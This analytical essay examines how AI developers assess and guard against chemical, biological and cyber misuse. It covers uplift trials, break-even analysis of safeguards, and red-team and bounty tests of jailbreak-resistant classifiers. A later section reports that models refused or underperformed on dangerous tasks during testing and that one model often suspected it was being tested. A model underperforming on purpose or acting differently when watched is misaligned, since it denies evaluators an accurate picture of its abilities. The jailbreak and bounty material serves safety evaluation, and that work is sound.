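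In seven of the nine cases, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. It was lower in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to their method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

The largest factor in the increases varied. In some cases it was the number of attackers or the damage, and a developer who looked only at the chance of success would miss those changes. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. In the simulated experts' responses, attacking more often increased the risk of arrest and required more equipment.

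These models assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities, so they don't measure the effect of its safeguards. They also leave out improvements in defence. Data on attackers is sparse even in this field, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the models' exact figures for decisions.

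New kinds of attack pose a more basic difficulty. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this today, the number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero. An expert would have to choose a number of attempts with no past rate to start from. The same would be true of the new weapons in CB-2 and Critical.

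### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis avoids the need for an exact attack rate. The analyst calculates how often attacks would have to happen for a safeguard to be worth its cost, and then asks whether the real rate is likely to be higher or lower. If a safeguard costs *K* a year and lowers an attacker's chance of success by *r*, the break-even rate is

*K* / (*r* × *C*) attempts per year.

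Suppose a classifier costs $50 million a year, including the value of the harmless research it blocks, and lowers a novice's chance of success per attempt from 1 to 0.2 percent. If a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage, the classifier reduces the expected damage from each attempt by $80 million (0.008 × $10 billion). It pays for itself if novices make more than 0.625 attempts a year, or five in eight years.

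If experts think the true rate is between two and 200 attempts a year, they don't need a more exact estimate, because the classifier is worth having at both ends of the range. More research on the rate would be useful only if the range included the break-even rate of 0.625 attempts a year.

Now suppose that a second safeguard, with the same cost, lowers an expert team's chance from 40 to 30 percent, and that a success would do $1 trillion of damage. The break-even rate is one attempt every 2,000 years. Even someone who thought such attacks very unlikely might accept this safeguard. (These figures are also made up.)

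The method can also show how wrong an estimate would have to be to change a decision. If Righetti's figure of $100 billion a year were right, a $50 million safeguard would have to prevent 0.05 percent of that harm to be worthwhile. If his figure were 100 times too high, the safeguard would have to prevent 5 percent.

This makes break-even analysis a good fit for capability thresholds. A developer could publish the attack rate at which each safeguard becomes worthwhile without claiming to know the true rate, and outsiders with better information could compare the two. Publishing the break-even rate would also reveal the developer's judgement about cost. The NRC left a similar judgement unexplained when it decided what private guards could reasonably face.

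But the analyst still needs values for *r* and *C*. A test may show that a classifier stops most novices from using one company's model, but some of them may switch to another. If half of those stopped found an equally useful model elsewhere, *r* would halve and the break-even rate would double to 1.25 attempts a year. The damage from a new pandemic, *C*, is so large and uncertain that an analyst could justify almost any safeguard by choosing a high enough figure.

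The answer also depends on whose costs and benefits the analyst counts. The company pays for the classifier, which mostly protects people outside the company. If the company would bear only 1 percent of the damage from an attack, its break-even rate would be 62.5 attempts a year instead of 0.625. At ten attempts a year, the classifier would save society much more than it costs but would still lose the company money.

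## Testing models against the assumed novice and expert

Before releasing a model, a developer can study the chance that an attempt succeeds better than the other three quantities in the harm formula. The most direct method is an uplift trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the assumed attacker, give some of them the model, set everyone the same task and compare how many succeed with and without it. Large trials take months, and the real task would be making a weapon, so developers rely mostly on substitutes such as written tests and experts' opinions.

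An uplift trial resembles the mock attacks on nuclear plants, which test how well the defence works with the guards at their posts. In an uplift trial, however, researchers usually turn the model's safeguards off, so the result shows how much the model could help an attacker who got past them.

### From a profile to a test

To turn an actor profile into a test, a developer has to decide who will play the attacker, which harmless task will stand in for the weapon, and what the comparison group may use. It also has to remove the model's refusals, which would hide help that someone with a jailbreak could get, and to get the model to perform at its best, which researchers call elicitation.

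OpenAI wants its tests to approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract from a model. It uses the model's strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks). It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people may later find better ways to use the same model.

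These rules mix two kinds of attacker. OpenAI's High threshold assumes a novice in biology or chemistry, but building the best scaffold takes a skilled programmer. The mixture makes sense if someone publishes the scaffold and the novice downloads it, but it overstates the danger from a novice who only types questions into a chat window.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, which have no human participants, and decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model has reached a threshold. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to release. If a model scores below the set levels, OpenAI's internal safety group may conclude that the model has not reached High. The group can also ask for slower studies, including laboratory trials. Even if an automated test shows that a model can explain how to fix a failed procedure, it doesn't show whether the chemistry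 graduate would understand the explanation and carry it out.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing people without AI, the AI by itself, and people with the AI. They measure uplift as a ratio:

*U* = performance with the model / performance without it.

The ratio can be large even when the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ is small. A rise from 0.1 to 1 percent and a rise from 10 to 100 percent are both tenfold, but the first adds 0.9 percentage points and the second adds 90. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, that sign could easily be false, because even if each person had a 26 percent chance of succeeding without the model, a group of ten would have no successes about 5 percent of the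 time (0.74¹⁰).

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

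The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Forecast for the core tasks, from a companion survey | 12% | 27% |

The small difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance. The difference in growing cells fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 means no effect, so the models could have helped a lot, made no difference or slightly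 reduced the chance of success.

People with the models also tended to get further before failing. Their success rate was higher at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rate they actually saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of finding a significant difference if the models had doubled the odds of success.

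Vaccaro and colleagues recommend asking instead whether a trial rules out an effect big enough to worry about, such as a fivefold increase. For the core tasks, Hong and colleagues' range for the ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, which rules out a fivefold increase but not a doubling. The whole range is also far below the 11-fold increase for science graduates that Righetti imagined in his estimate of yearly risk, though he was describing a more capable model.

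A real weapon would take more than three steps, and small gains might compound. If a model made each of ten independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would make success in all ten about 29 times as likely (1.4¹⁰). But the steps are unlikely to be independent, since someone who is good at one is probably good at the next. Over the three core tasks, independent gains of 1.4 would have given a ratio of 2.7, but Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis gave 1.3.

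The internet group's result is also worrying in itself, because five people with almost no experience completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher or AI. They did each task separately, and some tasks were easier than in real research, so the result does not show that they could run a whole project. An uplift threshold still does not include what they achieved, because it measures only what the model adds.

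### Novices on written and computer-based tasks

Models helped novices much more in a trial run entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program. They worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

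Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the accuracy figures is about 3.5. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent without, while experts without models scored 22.2 percent. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices weren't using the models' full capabilities.

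The models gave participants no advantage in one virus-design task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result. If their explanation is right, much of a model's uplift on such a task may come from finding the right document, and a better search engine could reduce that uplift.

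In one of Anthropic's own smaller trials, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. But Vaccaro and colleagues also cite studies by OpenAI and Meta, and they criticise developers' studies in general for small samples, missing comparison groups and inconsistent methods.

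In April 2026, Anthropic reported two more trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biology scenarios. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the comparison group to 0.68 with an agentic form of the model. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

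That is a clear improvement, but it may not mean that more attacks would succeed. If one critical failure is enough to ruin the work, a plan with four such failures is no more likely to succeed than a plan with seven. Written scores may therefore rise well before the chance of making a weapon does. This makes them useful as an early warning, but hard to convert into *p*₁.

### How participants differ from the assumed attacker

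None of the participants was trying to hurt anyone. Hong and colleagues paid theirs by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, but 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. A committed attacker might persist longer. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Anthropic hired contractors for its planning trial.

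Participants in trials also have less time than a real attacker could take. Those in Hong and colleagues' trial had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, and could not study at home. In the survey that Righetti cites, respondents expected most successes to come from people who worked for at least a year. Other trials were even shorter, with thirteen hours at a computer or two days of planning.

Hong and colleagues required participants to work alone and blocked email and messaging. CB-1 also covers groups, in which whoever turned out to be good at growing cells could do it for everyone.

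The laboratory trial is probably biased in the other direction by money and materials, because its participants had a free laboratory and a stock of supplies, while the chemistry graduate would have to find and pay for his own. He could fail or attract police attention before he started any of the work in the trial. Planning trials can include buying materials, but only on paper, so they do not test whether a supplier would ask questions.

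The participants' backgrounds did not fully match the profile either. Most of Hong and colleagues' participants were undergraduates, and 18 percent came from the humanities or other non-scientific fields, whereas Anthropic's example of a beginner has a science degree. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience evaluating AI models or writing prompts, so they may have got more help from the models than an ordinary graduate would.

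Some of these differences could make the trials overstate the danger and others could make them understate it, so the trials can't provide a simple upper or lower limit. The age of the models is easier to interpret. Most of the laboratory trial took place before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Later models make fewer mistakes in written plans, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But higher test scores don't establish that later models would help novices more, because models had already outperformed experts on some written tests when they gave these novices only modest help.

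### Whether tacit knowledge still protects against novices

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If making a weapon depends on it, a novice could fail even with perfect written instructions. Researchers disagree about how much protection this still provides.

Hong and colleagues' participants seem to have run into this barrier. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the group with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

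Zhang and colleagues argue that models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Their participants could do on a computer what once required years of training. But none of them had to handle cells or equipment, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect in a laboratory remains an open question. Their results are good evidence about expertise that can be written down, but much weaker evidence about manual skill.

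The laboratory trial also contains evidence against the barrier. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Assembling DNA proved much harder than expected, and the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for it. Those errors are a gap in written knowledge, which a better model could close without teaching anyone hands-on skills. Hong and colleagues report that newer systems built for biology make fewer of them.

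Novices in 2025 therefore faced at least two obstacles, bad advice and difficulty carrying out good advice. Better models may remove one much sooner than the other. A developer that relies on novices' lack of tacit knowledge for protection needs to know which obstacle is stopping people. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and record which obstacle makes people fail.

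### Approximating an expert team

No trial can recruit the attackers in CB-2 and give them the real task. The work would be dangerous and could take years, and a designer can't be sure a new weapon works without making it. Anthropic therefore tests parts of the work with smaller groups, safer tasks and much less time.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model added nothing to a simple web search, and 4 means its insights matched those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4. When chemists disagree this much, adding or removing one member could change a small panel's verdict.

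Anthropic's exercise with Frontier Design Group came closer to CB-2's question of whether a model can replace a missing specialist. Five teams, each including a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

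Anthropic agrees that the general biologists largely made up for their lack of expertise. This suggests that the model could replace a specialist, at least in a planning exercise. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the gap would have been without it. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but nobody tested this. Planning a defence for a crop is also a different task from developing a weapon and getting it to work.

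Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because the model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. These weaknesses matter for a team without a world-leading specialist, because the team might not notice the mistakes.

According to passages from the system card quoted by thezvi, graders in the November exercise with Mythos 5.2 estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no plan had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. An evaluator could emphasise either the large time saving or the low feasibility scores, and thezvi doubted that these methods would detect a sudden advance soon enough.

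Automated tests can provide a firmer comparison with people. In one, Anthropic compares Mythos Preview with 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology on designing RNA sequences. *Section 2* reports that the model performed above the 75th percentile of that market on average but did not consistently match the 90th. An expert team would need this skill and many others, including some that no computer test can measure.

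Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking how well results on a safe task predict results on similar tasks before using the safe task as a substitute for a dangerous one. They suggest requiring it to account for more than a quarter of the variation in results on the similar tasks, a low threshold that could leave almost three-quarters unexplained. Extrapolating from the safe tasks to the weapon would still depend on judgement.

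The model may also behave differently during a test. Anthropic noticed that the version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks, though it thought this had little effect on its conclusions. Mythos 5.2 more often suspected that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI's framework calls for either an elicitation method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

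### The "cannot rule out" rule

When tests are inconclusive, the decision to apply safeguards depends on the burden of proof. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help with weapons to require ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. Under this rule, a developer applies the safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold.

The same trial can lead to opposite decisions about safeguards, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a company considers a doubling of novices' success significant. Hong and colleagues' range for the core tasks, 0.24 to 2.62, includes both no effect and more than a doubling, so the trial doesn't prove that the model is dangerous or that it isn't. The model therefore gets the stronger safeguards if the company has to prove that it isn't dangerous, but not if critics have to prove that it is.

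The rule also gives developers more reason to run good trials. If a developer can release its model unless someone has proved harm, it benefits from running a tiny trial, which will rarely find a significant effect. Under "cannot rule out", the same trial would require it to add safeguards that a larger trial might show to be unnecessary. The NRC similarly put the burden on the nuclear plant when it declined to validate defences after inconclusive mock attacks.

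But once a developer has accepted the safeguards, it has less reason to find out whether the model needs them. Anthropic writes that it may spend less time determining whether a model has passed a threshold if the matching protections are already in place. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* observes that Anthropic's assessment now focuses on experts, because the company already treats several models as having CB-1 abilities.

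Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1, and that it has "conservatively" treated earlier models as if they do. Treating a model as passing CB-1 is therefore a decision to apply safeguards, and only weak evidence that the chemistry graduate would get significant help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains why the company considers the risk of catastrophe from known weapons low but not negligible with these safeguards.

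Anthropic handles doubt about CB-2 differently, by making an overall judgement of whether a model reaches the threshold. A strict "cannot rule out" rule would require it to explain why any remaining doubt was too small to count. In June it judged that Mythos 5 fell short, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It reached the same verdict on Opus 5 in July, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, using its revised definition of the threshold, which thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, considered harder to meet.

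Although Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, it restricted the model's help with biology research that could also serve weapon-makers. These restrictions may address much of the risk from ordinary users, but they are not the full set of protections that Anthropic recommends for CB-2. Erring on the side of caution is more burdensome for Anthropic at CB-2 than at CB-1, where the safeguards already exist. Anthropic itself decides how much doubt is acceptable.

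## Testing safeguards against the assumed attacker

Uplift trials leave out a model's safeguards, so developers need other tests of how hard those safeguards are to bypass. They must also derive a passing standard for these tests from attacker profiles that mostly describe whom a model might help.

### From a profile to a required strength

At CB-1, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong case that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. At CB-2 the case has to cover well-resourced teams, and at the threshold for automated AI research it has to cover teams backed by leading states. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific controls for each level. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models and now prefers to name the attackers the case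 must address, which brings the policy closer to a design basis threat.

The standard allows some failures. At CB-1, safeguards must be hard to circumvent "reliably, sustainably". A jailbreak that gives the chemistry graduate one answer and stops working the next day might be acceptable, because he needs many answers over several months. The same jailbreak could matter more at CB-2, where an expert team might need only a few answers that its members can't work out themselves. Anthropic doesn't specify how many answers or days would be too many.

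Anthropic's own commitments increase less from CB-1 to CB-2 than its recommendations for the industry do. For CB-1, it promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, the "Constitutional Classifiers". For CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong as those for CB-1, applied to more uses. Both minimums are based on earlier protections. Anthropic may well do more, but these commitments don't require it to build a stronger classifier just because the assumed attacker has more resources.

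OpenAI starts from the ways a model could lead to severe harm. For each, it selects safeguards, decides how to measure them and sets a pass level. Its framework describes three claims OpenAI could make about malicious users. Some of the evidence comes from red teams, groups that play the attacker.

| Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users can't get the dangerous help, even with jailbreaks | How often red teams succeed with given resources, results of public bounties |
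| Usage monitoring | OpenAI stops users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm | Detection rates, reviewers' response times, time taken to fix a known jailbreak |
| Trust-based access | The people who get access won't use it for the harm | Gradual release, with close monitoring for abuse |

These claims depend on different facts about the attacker. Robustness depends on his skill with prompts. Monitoring depends on his speed, just as guards at a nuclear plant have to reach intruders before they finish. An attacker who needs three answers may be done before a reviewer reads the first, while one who needs 300 gives reviewers much longer. Trust-based access depends on whether he can pass as a legitimate researcher. OpenAI's definition of a novice covers none of these facts, so its staff have to specify them before they can set a pass level. The framework gives no figures for those levels.

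Anthropic already gives some users trusted access. Its May 2025 summary of its safeguards describes vetting these users by hand before exempting them from its classifiers. Anthropic checks whether their organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and keeps information secure. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three tiers of access for security work. The least restricted tier is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic vets these organisations together with the US government. But vetting an organisation is a weak check on each of its employees, and it does not stop an outsider who steals an employee's account.

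### Estimating how much misuse safeguards deter

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT on a method for converting test results into an estimate of risk. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains it with the example of a hypothetical developer:

1. A red team attacks each safeguard separately and records how much effort it takes to get past.
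2. The developer combines the results to estimate how much the safeguards together would slow an attacker down.
3. It enters this delay into an "uplift model", along with results from capability tests and its threat model. The uplift model estimates how many people the delay would put off and how much risk remains.
4. After release, the developer keeps testing, for example through a bounty programme. If the estimated risk becomes too high, it strengthens the safeguards or changes who can use the model.

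Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people a year would try to make a weapon, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success without the model and a 1 percent chance with it. With no safeguards, the model would add an average of 0.9 successes a year (100 × 0.9 percent).

The red team finds that each new jailbreak takes 30 hours to develop. It yields ten dangerous answers before the developer blocks the method and closes the account, and opening another account undetected takes five hours. Someone who needs 40 answers must therefore spend

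4 × (30 + 5) = 140 hours

on the safeguards alone. If 20 of the 100 people would do that and the other 80 would carry on without the model, the model adds 0.18 successes a year (20 × 0.9 percent). The safeguards have prevented 80 percent of the added harm.

If somebody posts a jailbreak online that works for everyone, an attacker needs only the accounts, which take 20 hours. If 90 people are willing to spend that long, the model adds 0.81 successes a year until the developer fixes the problem. This is why the method continues after release.

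The hours are easier to measure than the number of people who would give up, since nobody keeps records of abandoned attacks. Those who persist are also likely to be the most capable. If the model raised each of the 20 persistent people's chances of success by 3 percentage points, and each of the other 80's by 0.375 points, it would still add 0.9 successes a year without safeguards. But deterring the 80 would prevent only a third of the added harm. A developer that assumed everyone was equally capable would greatly overrate its safeguards.

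A developer using AISI's method still needs to estimate the attack rate to show that the remaining harm is below a yearly limit. AISI expects more people to try to evade safeguards over time.

### Red teams and bounties as mock attacks

Red teams and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find and report flaws, are the closest equivalents to the mock attacks on nuclear plants.

| | Nuclear force-on-force exercise | Bug bounty | Red team |
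|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | A professional team | Outsiders who want the reward | Staff, hired experts, government testers or an automated system |
| Skill and budget | Limited to the design basis threat | Whatever participants bring | Whatever the organisers provide |
| Who judges | The regulator | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |
| After a failure | The regulator can decline to validate the defence and test it again | The developer pays the reward and fixes the flaw | The developer fixes the flaw or changes the release |

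A bounty doesn't limit participants to the skill level in an actor profile. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in an earlier challenge and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams passed all eight levels, and one of them used a single jailbreak for every level. The safeguards would probably have stopped most participants if they had acted alone. But novices can copy a published jailbreak, so the best team's result matters more than the average.

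A bounty can also involve much less work than an expert group could fund. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes a bounty on Anthropic's biological classifiers in which testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a serious jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. The 430 hours equal about 11 weeks of full-time work by one person, which is a reasonable match for a lone novice. But a CB-2 team would have millions of dollars, and at $100 an hour, $1 million would buy 10,000 hours, about 23 times as many.

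In the May version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it might later face attackers more sophisticated than its bounties and other tests could simulate. It aimed to develop a red-teaming method that would outperform the hundreds of people in its bounty programme combined, and hoped this would help it stay ahead of even large, state-sponsored teams.

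In October, Anthropic (2026) announced that an automated system had met the goal. The company compared the system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and equalled it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

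This is good evidence that the bounties had understated how vulnerable the classifiers were. It is weaker evidence about state-sponsored teams, because nobody compared the system with one. Anthropic also set the goal, built the system and judged the result. If attackers obtain similar tools, a defence that takes a skilled person weeks to break may delay an automated attacker by only a day or two. A developer that measures effort in human hours would then have to redo its estimates, even if its safeguards had not changed.

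A bounty can attract attackers much stronger than a novice, though the company offering it can't count on that. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes how Cathedral, a firm that works on cyber operations for the US military and government, broke into some of Anthropic's business systems. Its researchers had failed for several days before its AI agents found a way in through another company's software in under 12 hours. Anthropic said the agents did not reach its source code or model weights, and accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. The break-in tested Anthropic's defences against theft rather than its safeguards against misuse, but it shows how rules can limit a test, since a real thief would ignore them.

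Government testers can get help that ordinary attackers lack. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company let American and British government teams see its classifiers' scores while they tested. An ordinary user may see only that the system blocked a request, but a tester with the score can tell whether a change in wording came closer to working. This is a harder test for the safeguards than an attack by an outsider with the same skill and time. It resembles a nuclear exercise in which an insider gives the attackers information.

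A red team that attacks only the public product can miss a gap elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports such a gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's chats with contractors. A malicious contractor would not have needed a jailbreak to get past them. A mock attack on the whole company, starting with an attempt to get hired, might have found the gap.

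OpenAI's 2025 framework gives less priority to safety drills than before and more to continuous red-teaming. Continuous testing suits software that changes every few weeks, but a drill can also show whether staff notice an attack and respond in time, as a force-on-force exercise does for guards. OpenAI's monitoring claim depends on staff doing both. The framework partly covers this by suggesting red-team tests of each review mechanism and targets for reviewers' response times.

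Software is much easier to repair after a failure than a nuclear plant is. In plans from October 2024 that remain on its website, Anthropic (2026) describes patching a newly discovered jailbreak, retraining the classifiers and testing them again. Until a patch is ready, staff can change the model's instructions.

A nuclear plant's repairs have to satisfy the NRC. At OpenAI, an internal group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, then the chief executive or a delegate makes a decision that the board can reverse. OpenAI may ask outsiders to test its safeguards but doesn't promise to do so for every model. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers answer to a government agency with the authority to act on test results. If safeguards failed a test, such an agency could impose consequences outside the developer's control.

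### Open weights and weaker rivals

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, and most of the safeguards in these tests stop working. The developer can't monitor a model running on someone else's computer, close the user's account or make the user install a patch. Users can also train the model further (fine-tune it) until it no longer refuses harmful requests. One skilled person can do this and share the result with any number of novices.

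OpenAI's framework says that releasing a model's weights can require a new assessment, and that testers should try fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans such a release. Two of the framework's three claims, usage monitoring and trust-based access, no longer apply once anyone can download the model. The third, robustness, would have to depend on changes inside the model that survive fine-tuning, such as removing dangerous knowledge from its training data. AISI's last step also fails, because a developer that discovers a new jailbreak can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

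A safeguard also prevents less harm if the people it stops can switch to a rival's unprotected model. The developer's red-team results would not show this, because the rival's model does not make the safeguard any easier to bypass.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim.

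The case for the clause is that strict safeguards have drawbacks, such as blocking harmless research, and may achieve little if attackers can easily go elsewhere. The last condition is meant to stop developers from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. But it requires only that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's, so if the rival weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could do the same. The condition on overall risk is a better protection, though OpenAI assesses that risk itself. The assessment is also hard, because OpenAI's safeguards may still stop some attackers who don't know about the rival's model or can't run it.

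A nuclear operator has no such option. A saboteur could also choose the weakest plant, but the regulator then has reason to demand improvements there, and other plants must still be able to defeat the same adversary. No equivalent regulator covers every AI developer, and a model from one country can be used in another.

Anthropic also requires extra approval for its risk report if the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then explicitly approve the report, in addition to the executives who normally do.

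Anthropic has also committed to act if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a model capable of automating AI research can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, it will at least match their protection and delay its own work until it can. For models that have reached only CB-1 or CB-2, it instead promises a significant effort to match a rival's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but not necessarily a delay.

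## Cyber thresholds and attacks without a human attacker

Developers' cyber thresholds mostly describe only what the model can do, whereas their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons describe, at least briefly, a person who might use it. Leaving out the person makes more sense as models carry out more of an attack by themselves, but then a developer also has to plan for attacks that no person ordered.

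### The wording of the cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the cyber thresholds of six companies as of January 2026, including OpenAI's High and Critical levels. The table below combines OpenAI's wording with three later documents: OpenAI's governance framework and the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Developer and level | What the model can do | Who uses it |
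|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Not given |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or carry out new kinds of attack from a "high level desired goal" | Not given |
| OpenAI, governance Tier 2 | Same as High | "Small organizations" |
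| OpenAI, governance Tier 3 | Same as Critical | Not given |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Give "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale | Not given |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Substantially lower the barrier to, or cost of, an attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Not given |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and exploit flaws in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more to find | Not given |
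| Meta, Cyber 3 | Greatly scale up long-running fraud, extortion and scams | Not given |

The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus on two thresholds, one for models that significantly help non-experts and one for models that can carry out whole attacks alone. Of the six companies it lists, only Amazon and Microsoft mention the user's skill, so the published wording is better evidence of agreement about automation than about non-experts.

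OpenAI's "small organizations" could be a ransomware gang of five or a spyware company of 50. OpenAI doesn't specify their skill, budget or aim, though it does describe attackers in the same document's tiers for weapons, where it names a novice and an expert.

Google DeepMind describes who might steal a model at its cyber level, but not who might use it. It expects that well-resourced state actors might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. It still recommends only SL2 with added measures, which address insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. It argues that automated defences and changes in society could limit the damage from a stolen model, and that stronger security would slow innovation. This is close to a design basis decision because Google DeepMind names a stronger adversary and explains why it doesn't recommend protecting against it.

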